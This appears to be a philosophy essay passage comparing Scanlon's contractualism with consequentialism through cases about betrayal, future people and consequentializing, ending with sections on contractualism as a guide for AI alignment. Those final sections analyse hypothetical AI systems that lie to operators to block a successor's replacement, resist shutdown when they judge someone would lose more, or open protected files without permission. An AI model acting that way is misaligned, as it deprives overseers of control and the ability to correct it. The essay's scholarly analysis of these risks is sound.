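Another approach, *ex ante* contractualism, still compares individuals but takes account of how likely each burden is to fall on them. *Ex post* contractualism ignores that likelihood and considers the burdens on whoever ends up bearing them. Suppose a million people have the condition in the equal case, and any of them might be the one whom doctors could treat alone. A principle favouring that person gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of forty more years, while a principle requiring the shared treatment gives each of them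 five years for certain. Everyone has a strong personal reason to prefer the shared treatment, and nobody has to add one person's years to another's.

The same reasoning works against Jones, which is a problem for Scanlon. If a hundred million people are watching and any of them might have been in the transmitter room, each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of an hour's agony. People accept bigger risks when they drive to a bar to watch the match, so they would presumably accept a principle that lets the rescuers wait. Scanlon rejected the *ex ante* approach in 1998 because of a similar case, in which a medical policy benefits a vast number of people by forcing a few to undergo painful experiments. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon has since changed his mind, and others combine the two approaches. A combined view might protect Jones because his rescuers know exactly who is in pain, but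 its defenders would need to explain why that knowledge matters so much.

Parfit would drop the individualist restriction and give extra weight to people who are worse off. He says contractualism would still be a clear alternative to utilitarianism, and he is right, because utilitarians ignore distribution. But other consequentialists take it into account. Suppose one of them counts each year of life between 30 and 35 double, and each year after 70 as a quarter of a year. In the unequal case, Jack's forty years then count as forty-five, and it takes thirty-seven others to outweigh him. In the equal case with six others, the shared treatment counts as seventy years, against forty-five for treating Jack alone. With these invented weights, this consequentialist reaches both of Parfit's verdicts without asking what anyone could reject.

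Her method doesn't protect Jones against a large enough audience, and Parfit's may not either. If the extra weight given to the worse off is limited, enough small benefits can outweigh any burden. Hooker, as Suikkanen quotes him, says that if contractualists allow benefits to be added up this way, the contrast with a rule consequentialism that gives weight to distribution becomes "only a quite subtle one". Parfit wouldn't regard this as a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues in *On What Matters* that once Scanlon drops both restrictions, contractualism and rule consequentialism select the same principles.

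### People who exist because of our choice

Parfit's argument against the impersonalist restriction concerns future people, to whom Scanlon thinks we also have obligations. Suppose a community must choose between two energy policies. One, which Parfit calls selfish, would be somewhat better for the community's present members but would greatly lower the quality of life more than a century from now. At first it seems obvious that the people living then could object.

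But a choice on this scale affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century each policy will have led to a different population. The people who live under the selfish policy will have lives worth living and would never have existed under the other one, so the policy is not worse for any of them. Other people would have existed and had better lives if the community had chosen differently, but Parfit thinks that people who never exist can't reject anything. If only personal objections count, it seems nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting the selfish policy. Parfit would let existing people reject it on the ground that it makes things go much worse.

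Scanlon has said that impersonal reasons don't count here because, by definition, they aren't forms of concern that we owe to individuals. Parfit accepts this for the contractualist sense of "wrong", but he thinks that for the other senses we can't exclude the badness of outcomes by definition.

A contractualist might try to keep the restriction by attributing objections to positions in life rather than to particular people. Whoever lives in a flooded town in 2150 has reason to want it dry. But that doesn't give her a complaint about the policy, since no alternative would have put her in a dry town. She can say only that somebody else could have had a better life than hers. It seems better to accept that the selfish policy is bad even though it is worse for nobody.

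But admitting this brings back the redundancy objection. If people can reject the selfish policy because it would make things go much worse, it is hard to see why that fact doesn't make the policy wrong by itself. Suikkanen uses the restriction to exclude such objections, but he concedes that the wish to avoid redundancy can't justify it. He suggests instead that people ordinarily reason from within their own lives, and that personal objections protect individuals from being sacrificed for the common good. Both suggestions are sensible in Jones's case, but they have little bearing on people whose existence depends on what we choose.

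Parfit thinks dropping the restriction would make little difference to most contractualist reasoning. If a policy would impose a great burden on me to give many other people small benefits, I can still object to my burden, even if the outcome would be better overall. That is true, but others could then object that sparing me makes the outcome worse. We would have to weigh their objection against mine, and I could no longer be sure of winning just because I have the most to lose.

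Scanlon could instead leave the selfish policy outside his theory, as he does with cruelty to animals, and say that we have strong impersonal reasons against it. His test would stay distinctive, but he would have to give up his claim that it covers what we owe to future people, at least in cases like this one. The badness of the outcome would then be enough to rule out the policy without the test.

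### What a difference in verdicts proves

Suikkanen argues that because Scanlon's limits on objections affect which principles survive, contractualism is a substantive theory and therefore can't be redundant. The cases of Jones and Jack support the claim that it is substantive, because the test's verdicts often differ from those reached by adding up harms and benefits. But a method can produce distinctive verdicts, even correct ones, without explaining what makes them correct. An astrologer's forecasts may differ from a meteorologist's and sometimes be right, even though the planets don't cause the weather.

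The test may give the right verdict in the unequal case for the wrong reason. It favours Jack, and Parfit agrees that this is plausible when the number of others isn't too large. But the test favours Jack because he stands to gain eight times as much as anyone else, whereas Parfit thinks what matters is that Jack would otherwise die forty years before the others. In the equal case, Jack can still gain forty years, but he is no longer worse off than the others to begin with. The test still favours him, and most people will agree with Parfit that this is a mistake when there are a million others. So Parfit explains the unequal case better than the test does.

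The case of Jones can't show whether unjustifiability explains anything, because a contractualist, a follower of Ross and a rule consequentialist can all say that the rescuers should turn off the transmitter. Suikkanen has since become inclined to accept both contractualism and rule consequentialism, as two ways of representing the same moral reality. If he is right, contractualists can't use their verdicts to show that their explanation is correct.

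The lawn case is better evidence for contractualism, because neither adding up days on the grass nor comparing them person by person shows that the racial rule is wrong. Something else must make it wrong, and an excluded person might naturally say, "You have no reason to offer me for this." But a critic can answer that the rule is wrong because it is racist, and that the excluded person is only pointing this out.

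## Whether reasons about harm are reasons to promote good outcomes

Suppose the critics are right that it is wrong for Ben to tell Ana's secret because it harms her, and that her being able to object adds nothing. We still don't know what kind of reason the harm gives him. It may be a reason to minimize harm of this kind, whoever causes it, or a reason not to do this to her. Usually the difference doesn't matter, because by not betraying Ana, Ben also keeps the number of betrayals down. It matters when he can prevent other people's betrayals only by committing one himself.

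### The teleological conception of value

In the second chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argues against what he calls the teleological conception of value. According to Hurka's *Value and Friendship* (2006), this conception holds that only states of affairs have value and that the only appropriate response to value is to promote it. On this view, valuing something always means having reason to bring about more of it or to keep it in existence.

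Scanlon's main counterexample is friendship. Someone who values friendship may want more friends and be glad when other people make friends. But Scanlon thinks her first reasons are to be loyal to the friends she has, to care about their interests and to spend time with them. If she betrayed one friend to make several new ones, we wouldn't take this as a sign of how much she valued friendship. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book, connects the example with Scanlon's general view that being something to promote is only one of many forms value takes.

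Hurka replies that a teleological account can explain friendship if it includes three claims. The first is that friendship consists mainly in caring about good things in a friend's life, such as her happiness. The second is that those things have more value from my point of view than the same things in a stranger's life, because my friend and I share a history. The third is that caring about something good is always worth less than the thing itself, perhaps a quarter as much.

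Suppose a friend's happiness counts as 8 from my point of view and a stranger's as 4. If I sacrifice my friend's happiness so that someone will come to care about the stranger's, I lose 8 and gain 1. Hurka can therefore agree with Scanlon that I shouldn't make this sacrifice, although enough new friendships between strangers would outweigh my friend's happiness.

This works well for sacrificing a friend's happiness, but less well for lying to her or cheating her. Hurka deals with those cases by pointing out that the teleological conception concerns only reasons that come from values, so someone who accepts it can also accept side constraints that have some other source. His defence is fair, but it means that even if the teleological conception is entirely correct, consequentialism doesn't follow, because Ben's reason not to betray Ana might not come from values.

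Scanlon also grants that the teleological conception is plausible for pleasure and pain, and much of the harm at issue in the redundancy objection is pain. If pain is simply something to reduce, harm seems to support consequentialism better than friendship does. But pain can matter in two compatible ways. Everyone may have reason to reduce Ana's distress, while Ana also has a ground for objecting to the person who causes it.

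### One betrayal to prevent five

Five people are each about to sell a magazine a secret that a friend told them in confidence. Ana is better known than any of these friends, and if Ben gives the editor her secret, the editor will drop the other five stories. Ben has no other way to stop those stories. All six disclosures would hurt equally, and nothing else is at stake.

As in the gossip's case, a neutral count favours telling and a side constraint against betrayal forbids it. (The count assumes that we may add up different people's losses.)

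If harm is a ground for objecting to how one is treated, Ben doesn't face six equal complaints. Ana could say to him, "You told them what I asked you to keep to yourself." Each of the other five could say the same to the friend who sold her secret, but she can say to Ben only that he could have prevented it. Ridge's point that objections must be agent-relative doesn't explain this difference, because all six can make the agent-relative objection "my secret would come out."

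So we can believe that harm makes betrayal wrong without believing that Ben should minimize it. But we haven't explained why Ana's complaint should take priority over the complaints of the five people whose betrayals Ben didn't prevent. Saying that betraying someone is worse than failing to prevent a betrayal just restates the constraint. Ross could accept the constraint as basic, while Scanlon would look for an explanation in the principles people could reasonably reject.

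Pettit reads Scanlon's justifiability requirement as a side constraint that is relative to both the agent and the time. On this reading, it would be wrong for Ben to do something unjustifiable today even if this led other people to do fewer unjustifiable things, or led Ben himself to do fewer later.

This shows how Ben should respond once he knows that an act is unjustifiable, but not that giving the editor Ana's secret would be unjustifiable. If no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets people break one confidence to save five, Ben could reveal the secret without violating any constraint of this kind.

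Scanlon explains why his theory doesn't automatically allow such exceptions by comparing it with rule utilitarianism. If the only point of a rule is to promote some value, and breaking the rule would promote that value better, there seems to be no good reason to keep it. Rule utilitarianism then "collapses" into a theory that judges each act by its results. Scanlon thinks his own theory avoids this collapse because people's reasons for wanting security concern how a principle would affect their lives in general. His theory would collapse only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing an exception whenever the benefits of a particular act outweighed its direct impact on the victim. People can reasonably reject that principle as long as security has some weight of its own.

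That is a good answer to the charge of automatic collapse, but it doesn't settle Ben's case. The five friends also want security. As with the surgeon's five patients, anyone who didn't know her position would be more likely to be one of them than Ana. Scanlon needs to show that being safe from one's own confidant matters more than a lower overall chance of exposure.

### Counting one's own wrongs for more

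Part of consequentialism's appeal is the thought that choosing a worse outcome over a better one is always wrong. Philippa Foot considered this the main source of its appeal, as Jonas Olson reports in *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction* (2007). Someone who accepts the thought but also believes that Ben must keep quiet can try to reconcile the two by saying that keeping quiet leads to the better outcome *relative to Ben*.

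Redescribing a constraint in this way is called consequentializing. Two of its best-known defenders, James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, allow each agent to have a different ranking of outcomes and hold that each should bring about the outcome highest in his own ranking. We can give Ben a ranking that counts a betrayal he commits as 10 units of badness and anyone else's as 1. The ranking for Cara, one of the five people about to sell a secret, counts her own betrayal as 10 and everyone else's as 1.

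| Point of view | Badness if Ben tells | Badness if Ben keeps quiet | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 5 | Ben tells |
| Ben's | 10 | 5 | Ben keeps quiet |
| Cara's | 1 | 14 (her own 10, plus 4) | Ben tells |

Ben's ranking now agrees with the constraint. Ben and Cara apply the same rule but rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders. Cara's ranking doesn't excuse her, since she can always avoid the 10 units by not selling her friend's secret.

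If there were eleven sellers instead of five, keeping quiet would count as 11 and Ben's ranking would favour telling. To represent an absolute constraint, we would have to give his own betrayal a weight that no number of other people's betrayals could exceed. A finite weight may suit those who think constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake, but they have to decide how much is enough.

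The weights also need changing when Ben can prevent his own later wrongs. Suppose five other friends plan to confide in him next month, and he knows from experience that he would betray them all. If he betrays Ana today, they will hear about it and tell him nothing. (They wouldn't believe a warning.) If each betrayal by Ben has a badness of 10, betraying Ana leads to a total of 10 and keeping her secret leads to a total of 50, so the ranking favours betraying her. But a constraint of the kind that Pettit finds in Scanlon forbids Ben to betray Ana even to prevent his own later betrayals.

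One might answer that Ben should resolve to keep his friends' secrets next month, but whether that is realistic depends on how much control he has over his future self. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, discusses a similar question about someone who ought to accept a book for review if he could rely on himself to write the review, but who may do better to decline because he knows his own record. If Ben can't rely on himself, the ranking has to count only his *present* betrayal as 10 and each later one as 1. Keeping quiet then counts as 5 and telling as 10, so the ranking again agrees with the constraint that he should keep quiet.

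But next month, the five betrayals will count as 10 each and today's betrayal of Ana as only 1. Ben will then rank the outcome in which he betrayed Ana above the one in which he didn't, reversing today's ranking, even if he has learned nothing new. The two rankings are consistent because each is relative to a different time, but it is strange to call them views about which outcome is better.

### Whether the ranking explains the verdict

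We gave Ben's betrayal a weight of 10 because we already knew which verdict we wanted. A weight of 3 would have favoured telling, and we had no other reason to reject it, so the ranking so far only represents the constraint.

A defender of the ranking could look for independent support for its weights. Hurka suggests that people should feel more shame at their own vicious acts than regret at similar acts by others, which would mean that their own vice matters more from their point of view. He seems right about shame, but Ben would be ashamed because he had betrayed Ana, so his shame presupposes that he had a special reason not to betray her. Ana could also complain that if he kept quiet mainly to limit his own vice, he was thinking about his record rather than about her.

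Paul Hurley, in *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* (2019), distinguishes two senses in which people bring about states of affairs. Anyone who completes an action brings it about, in what he calls the deflationary sense, that she has done it. Someone who gives money to prevent a famine also brings something about in what he calls the rationalizing sense, because her reason for giving is the state of affairs she hopes to produce. Hurley thinks that someone who keeps a promise usually brings something about only in the deflationary sense, because her reason is respect for the person to whom she made it.

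This distinction helps explain why consequentializing is so easy. An outcome can include the act itself, so we can always describe Ben as bringing about the outcome in which he doesn't betray Ana. It doesn't follow that he keeps quiet *in order to* bring about that outcome. Portmore would disagree, because according to Hurley he thinks all actions aim at making the world go a certain way. If he is right, we could use the ranking to state Ben's real reason. But that claim about action is at least as controversial as the claim about Ben, so it can't give the ranking much support.

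The buck-passing account of goodness creates a further difficulty. In the version that Olson defends, being the better of two states of affairs is just being the one that ought to be chosen or preferred. Suppose someone believes that we ought not to kill one innocent person to save two. On this account, she shouldn't say that killing the one would lead to a better outcome that we are forbidden to choose, because if we ought not to choose that outcome, it isn't better.

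This removes the puzzle about preferring a worse outcome, but it also prevents the ranking from explaining the verdict. If Ben's keeping quiet is better because he ought to choose it, we can't also say that he ought to choose it because it is better. According to Olson, Scanlon intended a narrower account on which some reasons don't involve value, so Ben's reason may not appear in a ranking of values. For the ranking to explain the verdict, "better relative to Ben" must mean something other than "what Ben ought to prefer", and it is not clear what that would be.

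There may even be constraints that a ranking can't represent. Suppose Ben has carelessly put himself in a position where he must betray either Ana or someone else. An absolute constraint could forbid both options, but a ranking will always permit at least one, given the usual rule that the best available option is permissible. Olson points to the underlying difference when he suggests that a side constraint forbids an act because of what the act is, without comparing it with the alternatives.

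A ranking can still be useful. The weights of 10 and 1 show exactly when a constraint would be overridden, and the case of Ben's later betrayals shows that the constraint has to be relative to time. But Ben's reason is that Ana trusted him, and the ranking represents how strong that reason is without explaining why he has it.

Pettit also doesn't think this kind of ranking supports consequentialism, though for a different reason. He thinks telling someone to honour a neutral value such as respect, rather than to promote it, amounts to telling him to promote his own delivery of respect, which is an agent-relative good. He can therefore accept the consequentializers' translation, but he uses "consequentialism" only for theories that give everyone the same neutral aim. Ben and Cara have different aims, so the rule they both follow isn't consequentialist in his sense.

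### Pettit's case for a neutral aim

Pettit's dilemma about what right acts have in common gave no reason to think that their shared pattern must be the promotion of neutral value. He offers a more direct argument in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000). It begins with the widely accepted idea that if an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone in the same circumstances. Applied to Ben, the argument runs:

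1. Ben judges that it is right for him to keep his friend's secret.
2. So he must judge that it is right for anyone in his circumstances to do the same.
3. Judging an act right commits him to there being a reason for him to prefer that it happen.
4. So he has a reason to prefer that he keep his friend's secret, and the same kind of reason to prefer that each other person does.
5. Sometimes he can get more people to keep secrets only by betraying one himself.
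6. If he keeps his own friend's secret anyway, he gives himself a special importance that universalizing was supposed to rule out.

Pettit concludes that someone who universalizes in this straightforward way should promote the keeping of confidences generally, even when that requires breaking one. To avoid this, Ben has to make rightness relative. He can say that keeping secrets is right by his standards when he does it and by Cara's standards when she does it. He is then not committed to preferring that Cara do what is right by her standards.

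Pettit thinks this escape is coherent but leaves the people who accept it without a common cause. He compares them to patriots of different countries, who can understand one another because each loves his own country. Similarly, Ben could show the five friends that they would have acted as he did in his place, but not that his silence served anything they all had reason to care about. Dreier proposes that judging an act right gives a person reason to want only that he himself do such acts. Pettit replies that this moves the relativity from the word "right" to the inference from rightness to preference, without removing it.

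The argument identifies a real drawback of constraints. Suppose a bystander thinks that Ben ought to keep quiet. None of the six betrayals would be hers, so if she ranks outcomes as Ben and Cara do, she counts each as 1 and hopes that he tells, even though she would have to condemn him for telling. She can consistently say that she has some reason to want Ben to do what is right and a stronger reason to want fewer betrayals, but her position is still uncomfortable. A neutral consequentialist avoids it, because on that view Ben, Cara and the bystander all have the same aim.

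The comparison with patriots seems less fair to Scanlon. Ben can tell the five friends more than that they would have done the same. If his argument from security succeeds, he can say that the principle forbidding him to betray Ana also protects each of them from being betrayed by their own confidant for other people's sake. They all share this consideration, and whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle is the same question for everybody. Only whose secret each person has to keep remains relative.

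Pettit would say that this still leaves step 6 unanswered. He thinks Ben needs a theory of responsibility to explain why his reason to prefer that someone keep a secret becomes a reason for him to act only when he is that person, and he doubts that anyone can design a plausible one. But if step 4 means that the reasons are equally strong guides to what Ben should do, it already assumes that his relation to Ana makes no difference. Ben agreed to keep Ana's secret when she asked, but he has no such agreement with Cara's friend. The same is true of anyone else in his position, so he can give the agreement special weight without giving any to the fact that he is Ben.

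In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit argues that a neutral aim conflicts with constraints less often than people suppose. Some goods depend on the attitude behind an act. When Ben keeps Ana's secret out of fidelity, he gives her more than his silence on this occasion, because he would also have kept it if doing so had been inconvenient. Pettit thinks this robustness is a consequence of what Ben does and matters because it lets Ana rely on him. A neutral count of consequences should therefore include it.

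This changes the calculation in the magazine case. If Ben tells the editor Ana's secret, he prevents five disclosures, but he doesn't make the five sellers faithful, because they were ready to sell and only lost their buyer. Ana loses Ben's fidelity as well as her privacy. If each disclosure is a harm of 1 and the loss of Ben's fidelity is a harm of F, telling does 1 + F in harm and keeping quiet allows 5. Keeping quiet is better whenever F is more than 4, and the bystander can agree, because this count gives no special weight to anyone's own wrongs.

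This result is attractive, but it is hard to say how large F is. Pettit still wants people who act out of fidelity or friendship to reconsider when they see a "red flag", such as a friend asking for help moving a body instead of furniture. Five impending betrayals look like a red flag. If the fidelity Ben owes Ana was always meant to give way in such cases, it is less clear that she loses much of it when he tells. Enough sellers would also outweigh F, however large it is.

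Pettit also uses robustness to explain why harming someone usually seems worse than failing to prevent harm. Someone set on harming you will try another way if the first fails, while someone who fails to help will leave you harmed only if nobody else steps in. That explanation doesn't fit Ben, who would gladly leave Ana alone if the five sellers changed their minds. So it gives no reason to count his betrayal of her more heavily than theirs.

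Pettit regards cases like the surgeon's as perhaps the hardest for his theory, and offers several replies. The options may be too different to rank, the act may weaken a useful norm or damage the agent's character, and even when the act would be best, it may require too great a sacrifice from the agent to be obligatory. These replies could justify Ben in keeping quiet. But if telling would still be best after we count everything, and Ben can bring himself to do it, Pettit has to say that Ben acted rightly. Ana could regret what happened to her, but she couldn't say that Ben had wronged her.

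## Whether an AI system guided by contractualism would reason from outcomes

Ana can't tell from Ben's silence whether he is keeping his word or has calculated that silence leads to the better result. People who build an AI system to follow contractualism can't as easily leave open how it reasons, because they have to choose a formula, a prompt or a set of training examples, and each favours some ways of reasoning over others.

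### What the proposals ask a system to do

Several researchers want contractualism to guide AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals and values. They give justifiability quite different roles.

Iason Gabriel uses justifiability to choose principles for AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoffrey Keeling object to aligning AI simply with human intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, because they think neither approach takes seriously the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect. They would align systems with whatever principles come out of a fair process. Justifiability would then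 constrain the people who choose the principles, but a system could follow those principles perfectly without considering whether anyone could object to them.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should approximate the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach if they could negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since such a negotiation is rarely possible, a system should choose among less demanding methods, such as simulating the negotiation, asking what would happen if everyone acted on a rule, or applying a rule that earlier negotiations support. It may also calculate expected utility, weighting each person's welfare, when the result is close enough to what people would agree to. So a system could follow this proposal and still reason from outcomes much of the time.

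Levine and colleagues' ideal differs slightly from Scanlon's. They assume that the aim is mutual benefit, and mention the solution that no one could reasonably reject only as an alternative. In one version, they measure mutual benefit by multiplying together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. Gains of 4 and 4 score 16, while gains of 7 and 1 score 7, although both pairs add up to 8. The system should use the method with the highest expected score after a deduction for the resources it uses. Agreement is literally a goal here, since the system tries to maximize a quantity. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version that centres on impartial deliberation. This would presumably bring the ideal closer to Scanlon's, because bargaining tends to favour whoever can most easily walk away.

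Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, stay closer to Scanlon's theory. In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person in the household, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker can object to disclosure on grounds of privacy, with a strength of 3. The partner can object to silence on grounds of autonomy, with a strength of 2, because he could make better-informed choices if he knew. The strongest single objection decides, so the assistant keeps quiet, and it would do the same if ten more people had objections of strength 2.

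Like Scanlon, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues don't use the verdict on an act as a premise in arguing about that act. Justifiability works here as a constraint that the act has to satisfy.

But the test assesses one disclosure rather than a principle for everyone, so it omits an important part of Scanlon's theory, the security people get from being able to rely on confidences. The strengths also represent how much each individual minds, whereas Scanlon's generic reasons would give the same objection to a smoker who happened not to care. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that the link between their ranking of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal, and that people could misstate their preferences to win.

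A prompt in *OMIT the Action* (2026), a paper on omission bias, tells a language model to consider everyone who would bear the burdens of acting or of not acting. The model must then choose the option whose grounds are "least reasonably rejectable overall". Because "overall" is ambiguous, a model might look for the strongest single objection, as Scanlon would, or add up all the objections on each side.

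Neither Levine and colleagues nor Marcos-Vidal and colleagues discuss the redundancy objection, nor does William D'Alessandro, who has examined whether contractualist AI would be safe. Applying the objection to AI systems is therefore an inference from the debate about Scanlon.

### Verdicts, considerations and maximizing

We can ask three questions about the home assistant: what it does, which considerations figure in its reasoning, and whether its behaviour can be represented as maximizing something. It keeps quiet, and it might be responding to the smoker's privacy, the likelihood of a quarrel, or the fact that the smoker could object.

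The redundancy objection directly concerns only which considerations give an assistant a reason to act. If the critics are right, an assistant that keeps quiet because telling the partner would expose the smoker already has the reason it needs, and adding "and the smoker could reasonably object" gives it no further reason. It doesn't follow that the assistant should have told the partner, or that it should try to minimize such exposures.

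In the system that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe, the arguments have premises about privacy and autonomy, but none about what anyone could justify. A critic could take this as a working example of redundancy. But the system also needs a rule for comparing the arguments, and it uses one that takes each person's objection separately. A contractualist will say that this rule depends on the idea of justifying an act to each person, and that without that idea we couldn't explain why ten objections of strength 2 don't outweigh one of strength 3. The system doesn't settle this disagreement, which is the same as the one over Pettit's sieve.

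We can almost always describe an AI system guided by contractualism as maximizing something. For example, we can say that it chooses the option whose strongest objection is weakest. But as with other cases of consequentializing, we learn very little from this description about how the system reasons. A system that actually estimates everyone's gains and multiplies them together, as Levine and colleagues suggest, does reason about outcomes, but one whose behaviour only happens to match the results of that calculation may not.

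An experiment shows how verdicts and moral outlook can diverge. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that followed instructions but had no safety training, and trained versions of it on sample answers revised to fit one of four "constitutions", or written sets of principles. Three expressed consequentialism, Kantian deontology and virtue ethics, the fourth described an agent subordinate to human beings, and none was contractualist.

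Each version became safer than the original on a test covering many kinds of harmful request, even when its safety examples all concerned harassment or all concerned illegal acts. But the versions differed in which moral statements they agreed with. For example, the narrowly trained consequentialist models agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with deontological ones.

The versions professed different views about why acts are right or wrong, and all of them became safer, though not equally safe. We still can't tell from this which considerations led a model to refuse a request. It might have learned separately to refuse and to talk like a Kantian. Del Pinal and colleagues care about the difference between outlooks because a model will eventually encounter cases unlike those in its training. They found that the constitutions that did best on familiar kinds of request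 didn't always do best on unfamiliar kinds.

### Justifiability as a goal

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI system with strict moral principles is not necessarily safe. A contractualist system might use any means to minimize the number of violations it expects to commit, or it might try to reduce its future violations only by means that aren't themselves violations.

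Suppose a system's operators plan to replace it with a modified successor, and it predicts that the successor will deceive ten people. D'Alessandro thinks the system seems to have a reason to prevent the replacement if it regards the successor as its future self, or as something whose acts it is responsible for. If a single lie to the operators would prevent the replacement, the minimizing system would lie, since one deception is fewer than ten. The constrained system wouldn't lie, though it might try to persuade the operators to change their plans. The two systems can differ in this way even if they agree completely about which acts are unjustifiable.

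An instruction to commit as few unjustifiable acts as possible makes an AI system reason from outcomes, even though the instruction mentions only justifiability. Pettit wouldn't call such a system consequentialist, because its aim concerns only its own acts, but it could still lie to its operators to avoid committing more unjustifiable acts later.

In D'Alessandro's most alarming case, an AI system accepts some philosophers' argument that having children wrongs them by exposing them to serious harm without their consent. If the system aimed to minimize violations and expected people to use it to help create many more lives, it might disable humanity first. But the argument relies on a consent requirement that isn't part of Scanlon's test. Someone whose life is going well has little reason to object to a principle that allowed her parents to have her, whereas a ban would heavily burden people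 who want children.

D'Alessandro also worries that an AI system that was certain of its own principles might dismiss human objections as irrational. This worry does apply to Scanlon, because his test protects people only if whoever applies it can recognise a reasonable objection.

### Resisting a shutdown

In this hypothetical example, an AI system controls a city's traffic lights, and its operators order it to shut down for the evening so that a technician can work on the equipment. If it resists, 10,000 drivers will get home slightly sooner, and each will gain 1 unit of well-being. But the equipment will stay live while the technician works, giving him a 1% chance of an injury that would reduce his well-being by 500 units.

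If the system adds up gains and losses, it should resist shutdown, because the drivers gain 10,000 units and the technician's expected loss is 5. It should resist even if the technician is certain to be injured, since a loss of 500 is still much less than 10,000. If the system instead compares expected losses pairwise, it must not resist, because the technician stands to lose 5 units if it stays on and no driver stands to lose more than 1 if it shuts down.

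In the reverse case, another system runs a patient's breathing machine. She would lose 1,000 units if it were shut down, but keeping it on would delay an upgrade worth 1 unit to each of 10,000 other people.

| Case | Cost if the system resists | Cost if it shuts down | Adding up | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | An expected 5 for one technician | 1 each for 10,000 drivers | Resist (10,000 against 5) | Shut down (5 against 1) |
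| Breathing machine | 1 each for 10,000 people | 1,000 for one patient | Shut down (10,000 against 1,000) | Resist (1,000 against 1) |

In the second case, the system that adds up gains and losses obeys its operators and the contractualist system doesn't. Contractualism doesn't guarantee that a system will defer to its operators, because it protects whoever has the most to lose, and that person may need the system to stay on.

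Even in the first case, the technician's protection depends on whether we compare people's expected losses (*ex ante*) or the losses themselves (*ex post*). If his chance of injury were 0.1%, his expected loss would be half a unit, less than the 1 unit a driver loses from the delay, so comparing expected losses would favour resisting shutdown. If we instead compared the injury itself, a loss of 500 units, with a driver's delay, the system should still shut down.

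Both methods also consider only what happens to people. A designer could tell a system to avoid the largest individual loss without mentioning justification, and it would reach the same verdicts as the pairwise comparison in the table. So a system may give the contractualist verdict for reasons that are all about outcomes for individuals.

Mutual benefit gives a less definite answer, because the result depends on which outcome we treat as the default. If the default is that the traffic system shuts down, the technician won't agree to leave it on, because he would be worse off in expectation, and if the default is that it stays on, the drivers won't agree to a shutdown. The drivers could compensate the technician. If each gave up a thousandth of a unit, he would receive 10 units, twice his expected loss, and everyone would gain by letting the system run. Without such compensation, we first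 have to decide whether the operators are entitled to switch the system off, which is what the agreement was supposed to settle.

So far the example has compared only one evening's losses, but Scanlon's test compares principles. One principle would let AI systems resist shutdown whenever they calculate that someone would lose more from the shutdown than anyone would lose if the system stayed on. A rival principle would require a system to warn its operators about the patient and ask them to wait, but to obey if they refused.

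Suppose operators wrongly ignore one such warning in a hundred. Under the rival principle, a patient in this position then has an expected loss of 10 units. Suppose also that under the first principle each person has a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units to a system that miscalculates and that nobody can switch off. Their expected loss is then 20 units, so people could reasonably reject the first principle, and the system should obey.

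If operators ignored one warning in ten, the patient's expected loss would be 100 units and the result would be different. A contractualist case for deference therefore depends on how often systems and operators make mistakes. A system that trusted its own calculations too much would underestimate the objection to letting it resist, which is another form of D'Alessandro's worry about systems that are certain of their principles.

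### When breaking a rule seems harmless

Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a common rule. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. For example, an agent might need a protected file on a shared drive but be unable to reach the research collaborator who owns it. In the other half, only the rule-breaker would benefit, and only slightly.

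When prompted to apply rules, the models did well on the easy cases, where the rule was appropriate, but much worse on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate a negotiation between the affected parties, they were almost perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. When prompted to choose between these methods first, their results were in between, with more accuracy on the hard cases than rules alone and shorter answers than simulated negotiation.

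Levine and colleagues decided for themselves which answers were correct, based on mutual benefit. Their results therefore show that models can reach those answers when a prompt leads them through the reasoning, but not that a follower of Scanlon should accept the answers.

Suppose that opening the collaborator's file would help her and the rest of the team, and that the agent is confident she would agree. She could still reasonably want protection that doesn't depend on an agent's guess about her wishes. Suppose a principle let AI agents open protected files whenever they were confident the owner would agree. If agents opened a million files a day and were right 99 times out of 100 (both figures are invented), 10,000 owners a day would have their files opened against their will. Others couldn't check an agent's confidence beforehand, just as they couldn't check whether a drunk driver was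 one of the few who drive safely.

Levine and colleagues give another example that avoids this difficulty. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours who would hear a New Year's Eve party have agreed to it. Nobody has to guess at their consent, so a system that knows they have agreed has good grounds for allowing an exception.

Murphy's objection to assuming general compliance is weaker for AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model may well treat similar cases alike. A consequentialist designer can then count the 10,000 wrongly opened files as real results of training the model to make such exceptions. The effects people could object to under a principle are nearly the same as the effects of the training, so justifiability adds less for the designer than it does for one person considering a single act.

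The difference remains even for an agent that decides only once, has no copies and knows that opening the file will harm nobody. Reasoning only from effects gives it no reason to wait for permission, though it might have another reason, such as having agreed to leave protected files alone. If it also cares about justifiability, it has the same reason for waiting that the professional driver had for taking a taxi, because other people can't check its grounds for making an exception.

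### If the system doesn't value mutual recognition

A person may keep to the rule about protected files because she wants to live with her colleagues on terms they could all accept. An AI system may lack that desire but could still apply Scanlon's test, just as a calculator can add up a bill without wanting anyone to pay the right amount.

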